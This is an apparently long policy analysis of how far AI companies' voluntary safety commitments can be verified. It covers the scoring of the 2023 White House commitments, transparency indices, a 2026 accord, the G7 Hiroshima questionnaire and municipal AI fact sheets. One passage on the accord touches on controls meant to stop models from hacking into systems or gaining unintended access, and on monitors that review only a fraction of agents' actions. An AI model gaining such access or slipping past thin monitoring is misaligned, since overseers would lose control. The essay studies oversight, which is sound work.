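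Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, each based on words from the White House text. The commitment on third-party reporting produced two indicators, and the one on public reporting produced seven. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total.

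For each judgement, the researchers looked for a document in which the company showed it had done what the indicator described. They began with research papers, technical documentation, policies and blog posts. They then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for anything they had missed, and read the documents it found. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because it let companies control their own scores, but it also means the study doesn't corroborate the companies' claims with outside evidence.

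A company earned one point if its documents were sufficient and zero if they were insufficient or the researchers found none. Two of the four researchers independently made all 480 judgements, and all four then settled the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 judgements, or 76%. But a little over half of the final scores were ones, so two people scoring at random in those proportions would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to vague commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published.

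### The scores

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. These differences do not show that the commitments changed anyone's conduct, because the researchers had no scores from before July 2023. The companies that signed first may already have been doing most of what the White House wanted.

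The averages for individual commitments ranged more widely. Provenance had the highest average, at 92%, followed by public reporting (64%), societal risks (55%) and information sharing (53%). Red-teaming, society's greatest challenges and third-party reporting each averaged about 35%. Model weight security averaged 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Both figures count Palantir as a zero. In the study's detailed tables, Palantir instead gets all three points by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models. This raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

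Default points also explain much of the high score for provenance. Eight companies did not make models that generate audio or images, so each automatically received all four points for labelling such material. The other eight averaged about 84%. Removing these 32 points and Palantir's three from both the points earned and the points available lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%, and Inflection's score from 37% to 27%.

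### How one phrase became a score

The commitment on weight security includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues turned this into an indicator, which a company satisfied if only authorised staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. The evidence had to concern weights specifically, so a policy on access to data or code was not enough. The table gives the study's summaries for six companies.

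| Company | What it had published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It built a tool that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights | 1 |
| Google | Its access controls admit only staff with a business need | 1 |
| Microsoft | It controls access to its AI technology and logs requests | 1 |
| Anthropic | It uses access management tools, but does not specifically mention restricting access to weights | 0 |
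| Cohere | Only employees whose role requires it can reach cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools | 0 |
| Inflection | It restricts access to data and code | 0 |

OpenAI's point is easy to defend, but Google's and Microsoft's are harder to justify because neither company's summary mentions weights. Google's summary also closely resembles the statement for which Cohere received a zero.

Anthropic's zero is also questionable. The company had published that it was introducing two-party controls to protect its weights, and the researchers gave it a point for this under another indicator. These controls require a second person's approval, and a company that uses them for access to its weights very probably restricts who has that access. Each judgement is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is OpenAI's entire lead over Anthropic. The 70-point difference between OpenAI and Apple is much too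 large for a few questionable judgements to explain.

### What a zero means

Cohere's score of zero could mean that anyone on its staff can copy its model weights. It could also mean that Cohere restricts access but has not said so publicly, or has said so somewhere the researchers did not look. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and note that companies often remove documents or bury them several layers deep in their websites.

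Only the commitment on public reporting included a general promise to publish. A company could have kept many of the others without publishing anything about them, and still scored zero on them. A lack of published information about them is therefore weak evidence of a breach.

Companies can also have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Describing in detail how a company watches for disloyal employees would help them avoid detection. OpenAI scored zero on whether it had a programme to detect insider threats. The study's entry cites a news article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but the researchers did not count press reports. OpenAI may well have had such a programme by the end of 2024.

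Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. This is persuasive for a bare statement that a programme exists, which would be of little use to a thief, but less so for the details an outsider would need to judge whether the programme works.

A point can also be misleading, because the researchers took companies at their word and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

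The scores therefore measure how far a company has shown the public that it kept its promises. They do not show that OpenAI kept 83% of its promises or that Apple kept only 13%. They probably also favour companies that publish long technical reports over those that do similar work but write less about it.

Companies sometimes claimed more compliance than the researchers credited them with. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing documents about its models. The researchers counted those documents as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only when a company shared more than it had made public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment beside what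 the company has done about it. Such a page gives critics specific claims to dispute, though it does not prove compliance.

### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely what the goal is and what evidence would show a company has met it. The 2023 promise to protect children specified neither precisely. They also want governments to tailor commitments to each company or its role in the industry, so that companies that don't develop models don't have to promise to guard model weights. The separate 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent were partly tailored in this way, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft.

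Their last recommendation is that commitments should let the public verify what companies do. For example, each company could publish a report six months after signing on what it did about each commitment. This would still be a self-report, but if every signatory had promised to publish, an empty section would be much harder to excuse. The report could also state what the company was doing before it signed, to help readers see whether the commitment had changed anything. To be useful as evidence, it would need claims that outsiders could test, such as which laboratory examined a model and when.

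### What companies disclose when outsiders ask

Wang and colleagues did not ask the companies to fill the gaps in their public documents. Two of the study's four researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, had already worked on an index for which companies were later asked to fill such gaps.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Its 100 indicators covered the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The team scored the companies from public information and let them dispute the scores before publication. The average score was 37 out of 100.

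For the May 2024 edition, the team asked 19 developers to report on the indicators themselves, and 14 did. The average score rose to about 58. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports improvements of six to seven points in each of the three areas. Some of the improvement came from companies disclosing information they had never published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that companies developed internal processes for preparing their reports. So at least some of the 2023 scores were low because companies had not published information they were willing to give when asked. This is another reason to interpret the zeros in Wang and colleagues' study cautiously.

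However, the 2024 average covers only the 14 companies that chose to submit a report and leaves out the five developers that didn't. If those five had matched the 2023 average of 37, the average for all 19 would have been about 52. Cohere and Inflection, which the team had scored in 2023, were not among the 14.

The average fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. By then the team had revised the indicators, adding questions on how companies acquire data and how people use the models, and had scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The fall therefore does not show that the same companies had become less open about the same matters. The three averages are also out of date, since developers have replaced most of the models they describe.

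The index gives points for disclosure, regardless of what a company discloses. A developer that admits to training a model on pirated books can earn the same point as one that lists the publishers it paid. This encourages companies to be candid, but it also means a high score is not evidence of good conduct.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices and sends them a survey. In its winter 2025 index, the reviewers used public material and survey responses from five of the eight companies, according to Fortune (2025). The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the participation of these five a win for transparency. The number of respondents did not rise in the next edition, in July 2026, when the institute graded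 nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, which leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai as the five that did.

The four companies that did not answer the questionnaire received the four lowest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They averaged 0.58 on a scale where a C is worth 2.0, while the companies that answered averaged 1.83.

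The grades do not clearly show that the reviewers penalised companies for not answering the survey. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts assessed 37 indicators using public materials as well as the survey, and the institute averaged their judgements. A company that ignored the survey could therefore still earn credit for what it had published. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores were 0.88 and 0.87, and both received a D for information sharing. Companies with little safety work to describe may have seen little point in answering. Not answering could still have lowered some companies' grades, because the reviewers would have missed any favourable facts those companies had not published.

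The outside scorers cannot force a company to answer, and they cannot check its answers against its internal records. They can embarrass a company that refuses, which matters more to companies that market themselves as responsible.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All the companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. The accord is voluntary and imposes no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

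Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. The accord does not specify what evidence would show that a company had kept these promises, but the table lists some possibilities.

| What each company promised | What would help show that it did so |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into systems or gain unintended access | A description of the controls, tests that outsiders can repeat, and prompt notice of failures |
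| An internal team that checks the controls and ensures that someone fixes any problems | The team's powers, the number of problems it found and fixed, and accounts from staff who are free to speak |
| Assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator | The auditor's name, its fee, the systems and records it could examine, and a report that the company cannot edit |
| An independent board committee that oversees the controls and receives the reports | The members' names, how often they met, and what they ordered the company to change |

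The board committee is the easiest promise to check because Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, and their filings normally identify board committees and their members. The internal controls are the hardest to check, because although a model breaking into another company's computers would show that the controls had failed, a long period without such an incident could result from good controls, luck or concealment.

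The external audits could provide the corroboration that Wang and colleagues' study lacked. But under the accord, the auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a monitoring system to review 1% of its AI agents' actions, an auditor who finds that it does so can truthfully report that it operates as intended, without considering whether 1% is enough.

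Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill this gap, but they would be writing the standards for their own audits. Each company also appears free to choose its auditor, and presumably pays it. An auditor that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, even if it is formally independent.

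Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. Public access to the audit results would make that confidence reasonable, but the accord sends the auditors' reports to the board committee, and none of the four promises requires a company to publish them or give them to the government. As in 2023, a company could keep every promise without outsiders being able to confirm it.

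If the companies do publish audits, clean ones will prove little as long as the auditors may be lenient. An audit that found a serious weakness, followed by a second confirming that the company had fixed it, would be better evidence, because a company that hired an auditor merely for show would be unlikely to publish the first audit.

The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Until a government does so, the accord has no inspection body. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. Before then, the task force could ask each of the six companies to name its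 auditor and the members of its board committee. An honest company could answer in one paragraph without revealing security secrets, so a refusal would be a worse sign than most of the zeros from 2024.

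## The G7 Hiroshima questionnaire for AI developers

The White House gave no reporting form to the companies that signed its 2023 commitments. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, later produced one for a similar set of promises. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, traces the form to the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which G7 leaders started at their summit in May 2023. That December, their digital ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

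Under the code's 11 actions, a developer should assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, look for weaknesses and misuse after release, publish what the system can and can't do, share information about incidents, and disclose its policies for managing risk. It should also invest in security, help people identify AI-generated content, prioritise safety research, work on problems such as climate change and disease, support international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. Most of these actions overlap with the White House commitments, and the wording is equally loose.

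In 2024 the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor the code's "voluntary application", according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). That summer, 20 organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The OECD launched the final version in February 2025.

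The monitoring that followed was limited. Under the 2025 rules, the OECD checked that an organisation was based in an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links. It published the answers in full but did not "assess or verify the substance". Organisations had to attest that their answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD could remove an organisation from its public list for knowingly giving wrong information or for acting inconsistently with its report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, both the chance of discovery and the sanction were small.

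### The 39 questions

The form that organisations completed in 2025, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had seven parts.

| Part | Questions | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave development |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How it protects model weights |
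| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Whether it gives information about the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Whether it trains staff in its risk policies |
| Labelling AI content | 2 | How users know that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Safety research | 4 | What it does to reduce social and environmental risks |
| Wider benefits | 4 | Whether it supports education about AI |

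All but one of the questions had an open text box with no minimum or maximum length. The exception asked whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, and required only a yes or no. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered yes, but a company could truthfully give that answer even if it had read only one incident report.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic answered

OpenAI and Anthropic each filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025. OpenAI's is 30 pages long and Anthropic's is 10. The table summarises their answers to four questions.

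| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe how your organization conducts testing" | More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, tried to break GPT-4o before its launch; the US and UK AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories have also tested models | See the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its Transparency Hub |
| "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" | It has a dedicated insider threat team, which monitors for unusual activity and can investigate | See the "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" section of the hub |
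| Whether it provides information about the sources of training data | Its system cards give general information, at a high level because of trade secrets | See the "Model Report" section of the hub |
| Whether it trains staff in its risk policies | New staff receive training, and all staff take annual refresher courses | All staff learn about its safety framework when they join, and acknowledge its security and privacy policies every year |

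OpenAI's answer on testing is specific enough to check. A journalist could ask METR, one of the laboratories OpenAI named, whether it had tested the model. From OpenAI's answer on training data, a reader learns only that some information exists elsewhere and that OpenAI has decided how much is appropriate to disclose.

OpenAI's answer on insider threats shows the value of asking directly. Wang and colleagues had given the company a zero on this point in their study of the White House commitments. The answer is self-reported, but it is an attributable claim that a former employee could contradict. OpenAI also wrote that only people whose roles require it can access unreleased model weights. Anthropic could have said something similar in response to the same question, which would have addressed another of the study's zeros, but it referred readers to its hub.

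Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 33 do little more than direct the reader to other pages. The hub may contain a fuller answer than OpenAI's, so the links aren't evidence that the company is secretive. But Anthropic can edit the hub at any time. A reader who follows a link in 2026 may find a different claim from the one Anthropic made in April 2025, and will need an archived copy to check. The OECD checked that the links worked, but that check didn't preserve the contents of the linked pages.

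### Who filed in the first round

By early May 2025, the OECD had published reports from 19 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon filed in October. The total reached 24 by late November, and Infosys, an Indian technology company, brought it to 25 in December, according to the OECD's register. It stayed at 25 until after a new version launched in May 2026.

Of the first 24 organizations to file, nine were Japanese and seven American. The 24 included cloud providers, telephone companies, a preparatory school in South Korea and a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral did not file, though Meta later answered the Future of Life Institute's survey.

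Some of the developers that did not file were ineligible. An organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule excluded Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Bogen and colleagues also list 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies could not file, although three of the 13 may qualify through the EU.

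Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the questionnaire submitted a response. Many small companies may not have known about the questionnaire, but these organisations did. Some may have had no advanced AI system to report on, but the low response rate suggests that even organisations that understood the questionnaire often saw too little benefit in answering it.

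### Three studies of the answers

The first analysis was the OECD's own *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), which examined 20 submissions and described the practices reported in each of the seven areas. It found, for example, that larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and to have more advanced evaluation methods.

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, most of them Japanese companies and four American, and discussed the results at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Their summary, *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, appeared on the OECD's website. The companies wrote for different readers, including regulators, business customers, the public and their own employees. Many were unsure how much to disclose and whether to describe a particular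 model or the whole company.

Both studies drew only on organisations that had filed reports. Bogen and colleagues tried to correct this by reading the 24 reports available by November 2025, collecting 110 responses to a survey open to people who had never used the questionnaire, and interviewing campaigners, developers, business users and some of the questionnaire's designers. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample probably over-represents people who already follow AI policy. Even so, about half of the respondents had heard of the questionnaire but did not know it in any detail. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study was published, but the study is fairly critical of how large companies answered.

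None of the three teams set out to check the answers against outside evidence. A press release from the OECD (2025) began by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", but the analysis behind it showed only that developers had reported such steps. An early summary, the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, noted that all participants reported several layers of measures to manage risk. Because every participant gave this answer, it can't help a reader tell careful organisations from careless ones.

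The less flattering results are more credible. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, most organisations said they told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content. A company has little reason to hide a watermarking system it has built, so most of those that reported none probably had none.

### Length, links and missing numbers

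The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages, but length was a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted 43 pages, the second-longest report in Bogen and colleagues' list, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic submitted ten pages, only one more than the German consultancy.

About a third of the organisations used links extensively, some to add detail to an answer and others to replace it. About a third also referred readers to their own earlier answers, as OpenAI did for the second question about outside experts. Some of this cross-referencing was sensible, because the 39 questions overlapped a good deal.

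Large developers with many published documents tended to link to them, while smaller organisations more often answered in the form itself. Bogen and colleagues thought it paradoxical that the companies with the most staff and public scrutiny could give less detail. There may be an innocent reason, since a company that has already published a long technical report gains little by copying it out. But the questionnaire then adds the least information about the companies whose models matter most, and a reader who wants to compare them has to piece together each answer from several websites.

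Most organisations also did not clearly distinguish measures in place from those they were planning or piloting. A statement such as "We use automated tools to detect misuse" could describe a system that has run for two years or a trial that began last week. OpenAI made this distinction at least once, when it listed the standards its governance follows and noted that one was still "under review for future alignment".

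The reports contained few numbers that would show whether a measure worked. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. If a developer reported that its filters blocked 940 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, an outside laboratory could repeat the test. It could not do so if the developer wrote only that its filters were "robust".

The wording of the questions was partly responsible. Bogen and colleagues point out that many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by saying that it has a policy. The companies' answers also differed in scope. Thirteen of the 24 described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Two companies could give different answers to the same question because they had understood it differently.

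### The case for describing practice without judging it

Defenders of the questionnaire reply that its stated purpose is to make practices visible and comparable and to spread good ones, and that it was never meant to be an audit. The OECD says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. On this view, criticising the reports for not proving compliance is like criticising a survey of hospital procedures for not proving that any particular hospital is safe.

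Supporters also value the internal coordination needed to complete the questionnaire. An employee who has to explain how the company handles incidents must find out who is responsible, and may discover that the lawyers and the engineers have different answers. Many companies told the Tokyo researchers that this coordination was as valuable as the published report. Officials make the same argument for the biological weapons forms. In both cases, the evidence comes mainly from people who completed the forms, and they may be inclined to believe the work was worthwhile.

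The reports may also help companies learn from one another. A small developer that has never set a threshold for dangerous capabilities can see how OpenAI describes its own. Business customers can use the reports to compare suppliers. All the reports are public, unlike most of the biological weapons forms. The open questions allowed very different organisations to take part. Narrower questions might have produced better answers from Google, but a company with eight employees might not have responded at all.

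These are good reasons to have the questionnaire, but learning from other companies requires much the same detail as checking on them. A developer deciding whether to copy another company's method needs to know whether that company actually uses it, what it costs and how often it fails. The vague answers therefore make the questionnaire less useful even as a description of practice. The comparison with a hospital survey also leaves out the G7's original request for a way to monitor whether organisations apply the code.

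The disagreement was sharpest over ranking. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at their June meeting, several participants strongly objected. They feared that scores would discourage companies from taking part and encourage those that did to tailor their answers to the scoring. According to the OECD's summary, ranking also "could penalise honesty". The researchers concluded that companies deserved credit for publishing even a modest report.

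Ranking companies by how safe their answers sound could discourage honesty, but that does not rule out scoring answers on how specific and checkable they are. Suppose one company reports that its testers found 12 serious flaws in a model and that it fixed nine before release, while another writes only that it tests its models rigorously. A reader ranking them by how safe they sounded might put the second company first. A ranking based on specific, checkable answers would put the first company ahead, whatever its testers had found. The Foundation Model Transparency Index works in roughly this way.

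Companies also have a less creditable reason to object, because comparison might expose their weaknesses. Bogen and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that a report does little for the reputation of a company with good practices if readers can't see that it does better than its competitors. Without a way to compare companies, the disclosure pressure that Grossman described is unlikely to develop.

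### What changed in version 2

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). It wanted a simpler form that would attract smaller companies and cover newer technology, such as AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or only use AI systems, and the form shows which questions suit each role.

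The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, but it also has about 40 lettered follow-ups. Most questions now begin with checkboxes, and many include space for an explanation. The table compares some of the questions and suggests what an outsider could check.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
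| Dangerous capabilities | How the organisation defines and classifies risks | Also whether certain capabilities trigger extra safeguards, and how it sets the thresholds | Whether it released a model that had passed its own threshold, if it publishes the test results |
| Outside testing | Whether and how it uses independent experts | Also whether government AI safety institutes take part | The institutes could confirm or deny their involvement |
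| Release decisions | No separate question | Who decides, on what evidence and with whose approval | Employees could contradict the account |
| Incident reports | Whether it uses them to identify risks | How it uses them to update its risk assessments and correct problems | Little without internal records |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Whether a programme exists | The type of programme, with a web address or details | Anyone could try to report a flaw |
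| Insider threats | Whether it has a detection programme | Which measures it uses, such as staff vetting and monitoring | Little without internal records |
| Training data | Whether it provides information about sources | How it does so, with links to anything public | Whether the linked pages name the sources |
| AI agents | No question | Which controls it applies, such as limits on tools, human approval and logs | Tests might reveal missing limits, but not missing logs |

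The greatest improvement is that more answers are definite. On the question about outside testing, a company must now tick a box for independent red-teaming, leave it empty or write something under "other", so it can no longer answer solely by praising collaboration. Readers can count how many companies did each. If a company ticks the box for a safety institute that never tested its models, the institute can say so. Grossman's argument requires statements that can be checked in this way.

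However, a ticked box can stand for very little. A company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" whether it pays outsiders to attack every model for a month or hired a consultant for an afternoon. The OECD does not ask for the testers' names, the model tested or the date. In the sections on the security of testing and cybersecurity, a respondent may describe its general approach instead of completing the list. Those sections would be easier to verify if the OECD required at least one recent example for each ticked box.

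The OECD only partly addressed the confusion between planned and existing measures. In a follow-up question about telling users they are dealing with AI, it invites companies to mention measures that are "planned, in testing, or applied only to certain products". When asked about agents, a company can tick "Not currently implemented", an unusually plain way to admit a gap. Most of the other lists have no column for planned measures, so a company could tick a box for a measure it has only piloted.

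The OECD still requests few numbers. Most questions have a field for "tools used" or "metrics used", but companies are asked to name their measures, not give the results. A company could enter "error rate" without giving the rate. One of the few figures the OECD requests is the staff time and money the organisation spends on compliance, and that question is optional.

Links have become more common because several questions now call for them. They are more useful when they support a definite answer than when they replace it, but companies can still change the linked pages. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that organisations answer within the form, explain each link, and state which parts of their report an independent auditor had checked, when, and with what findings. The new form has no general question about audits of the report itself. Such a question would have shown readers which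 answers had been independently checked.

If anything, the OECD now checks less than it did. Under the 2025 rules, it confirmed that organisations had answered every question and that their links worked. The disclaimer on the current register states that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication, and that organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy. Version 2 makes some answers easier for outsiders to verify, but they still have to do the checking themselves.

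### The second round of reports

The OECD asked organisations to file reports by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more by 19 November, bringing the second round to 35, compared with 25 in the first. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google filed again, and the Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time. Meta and xAI were still absent.

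Sixteen of the 25 first-round participants returned, and 19 newcomers joined them. Ten of the newcomers were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, whereas no French organisation had filed in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Japan, which had started the Hiroshima process, supplied the largest group in the first round. This suggests that organisations file partly because their own government encourages them to, so a company's absence may mean only that nobody asked it to file.

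Organisations that publicly promised to file do not have that excuse. Filing a report is also one of the few AI commitments that anyone can check without the company's help. At the launch, the OECD listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form, but six months later, in late November, only about 20 of them had a second-round report on the register. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those without one. They may have been late rather than unwilling, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

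Under the 2025 rules, an organisation that went more than a year without submitting a new report could lose its place on the OECD's list. For version 2, the OECD only invites organisations to update their reports annually. By late November, the reports from the nine organisations that did not report again, including Amazon, were all more than a year old and still on the register.

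## Fact sheets that AI vendors fill in for US local governments

The answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire were often vague, and the studies of it only partly explain why. American cities and counties use a similar form when they buy AI products. The evidence about this form is better because one team of researchers read the completed forms and interviewed people who had written and used them. The form's readers also have an advantage over most readers of self-reports because they are customers and can refuse to buy.

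### A form for public buyers

In 2023, staff at the city of San José, California, asked AI companies how their products handled privacy and data, but the companies were hesitant to answer. Other agencies had the same complaint. About 50 of them met that November and began what became the GovAI Coalition, according to *Government AI Coalition*, the group's account of its founding. By August 2025, the coalition had more than 850 member agencies.

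In March 2024 the GovAI Coalition released the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire for companies that sell AI systems to governments. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data, performance and biases, and the conditions in which it works poorly. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) calls the form the "nutrition facts" of an AI system. It says a procurement officer should require the vendor to complete the form, and the agency's AI specialist should then judge whether the product meets the agency's needs. Vendors can also submit a fact sheet unprompted to a searchable registry, where agencies can compare products.

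Whether a vendor has to fill in the form depends on the buyer. The GovAI Coalition planned from the start to tell vendors publicly that it expected them to fill in the form, but it left formal adoption to each agency. An agency can require the form by attaching the coalition's model agreement to a contract. The agreement obliges the vendor to submit a fact sheet and keep it up to date.

The coalition aimed to have 200 fact sheets in the registry by March 2025. Seven months after that deadline, the collection analysed in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) contained 39, including some that were not public, so the coalition had probably fallen well short. The paper also reports that the coalition reviews the forms mainly for completeness, not for accuracy or technical quality, so each agency has to evaluate the answers itself.

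### Scores for 39 fact sheets

Two of the study's four researchers scored the fact sheets on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy and Technology. An answer earned one point if it contained little or no relevant information, two if it was partly informative and three if it was substantive. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, but even there only 16 of the 39 fact sheets earned the top score. On training data, 22 earned the lowest score and 10 the middle one, so seven earned the top one. On performance, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. (The number of fact sheets with the lowest score for evaluation is given as 22 elsewhere in the study.) No answer on performance earned the top score. None of the vendors that reported results used a public dataset, so outsiders could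 not repeat the tests. Many vendors left the field for their responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

Most answers were relevant to the question, but many would have been equally true of a good product and a bad one. The table gives examples.

| Subject | What the vendor wrote | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It used "tens of thousands of images" | What the images show and where they came from |
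| Training data | It used "publicly available government webpages" | Which governments' pages, and how old they were |
| Performance | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | Which questions the vendor tested, and who marked the answers |
| Performance | A "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" | Whether the reports are correct |
| Poor conditions | Results "totally depend on the use case" | Any case in which the product fails |
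| Bias | A "mandatory human review process" | Who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system |

The 90% figure looks like the most useful of these, but it could be misleading if most of the test questions were irrelevant to the buyer. Suppose the vendor had tested a chatbot on 100 questions, 90 about office opening hours and 10 about who qualifies for housing aid. If the chatbot got all the questions about opening hours right and all the questions about housing aid wrong, it would score 90%, even though it had failed every question relevant to a city that wanted it for the housing office.

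An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with a completed example that showed vendors what a specific answer looked like. The example adapts IBM's fact sheet for a program that classifies sounds. It names the dataset, explains how the developers split it between training and testing, and gives values for three performance measures. It also notes that the program does worse with noisy recordings, and that nobody had evaluated the bias that might come from training it mostly on voices and music. However, IBM gave the program away, so it had less to lose by being candid than a company trying to win a contract.

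The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, since the researchers did not test the products. The scorers were experts in AI, and a procurement officer might have learned less from the same answers. The researchers report high initial agreement between scorers but give no figure. They also had to adapt the scale, which the Center had not designed for this form. The sample is small and self-selected. Vendors that chose to file are presumably more open than those that did not, so a random sample of companies selling AI to cities might well have scored lower.

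### Why vendors leave out the detail

The researchers also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Eight of the nine vendors had 50 employees or fewer.

Many vendors saw the fact sheet as publicity. One small company, which valued any exposure it could get, wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another vendor wanted to show how its product differed from the competition. The GovAI Coalition encouraged this view by making the registry a marketplace, and at a meeting in 2024 it named and celebrated the first vendors to file. A vendor that wants publicity only needs to appear in the registry. Frankly listing the product's failures would not help it, because the fact sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads.

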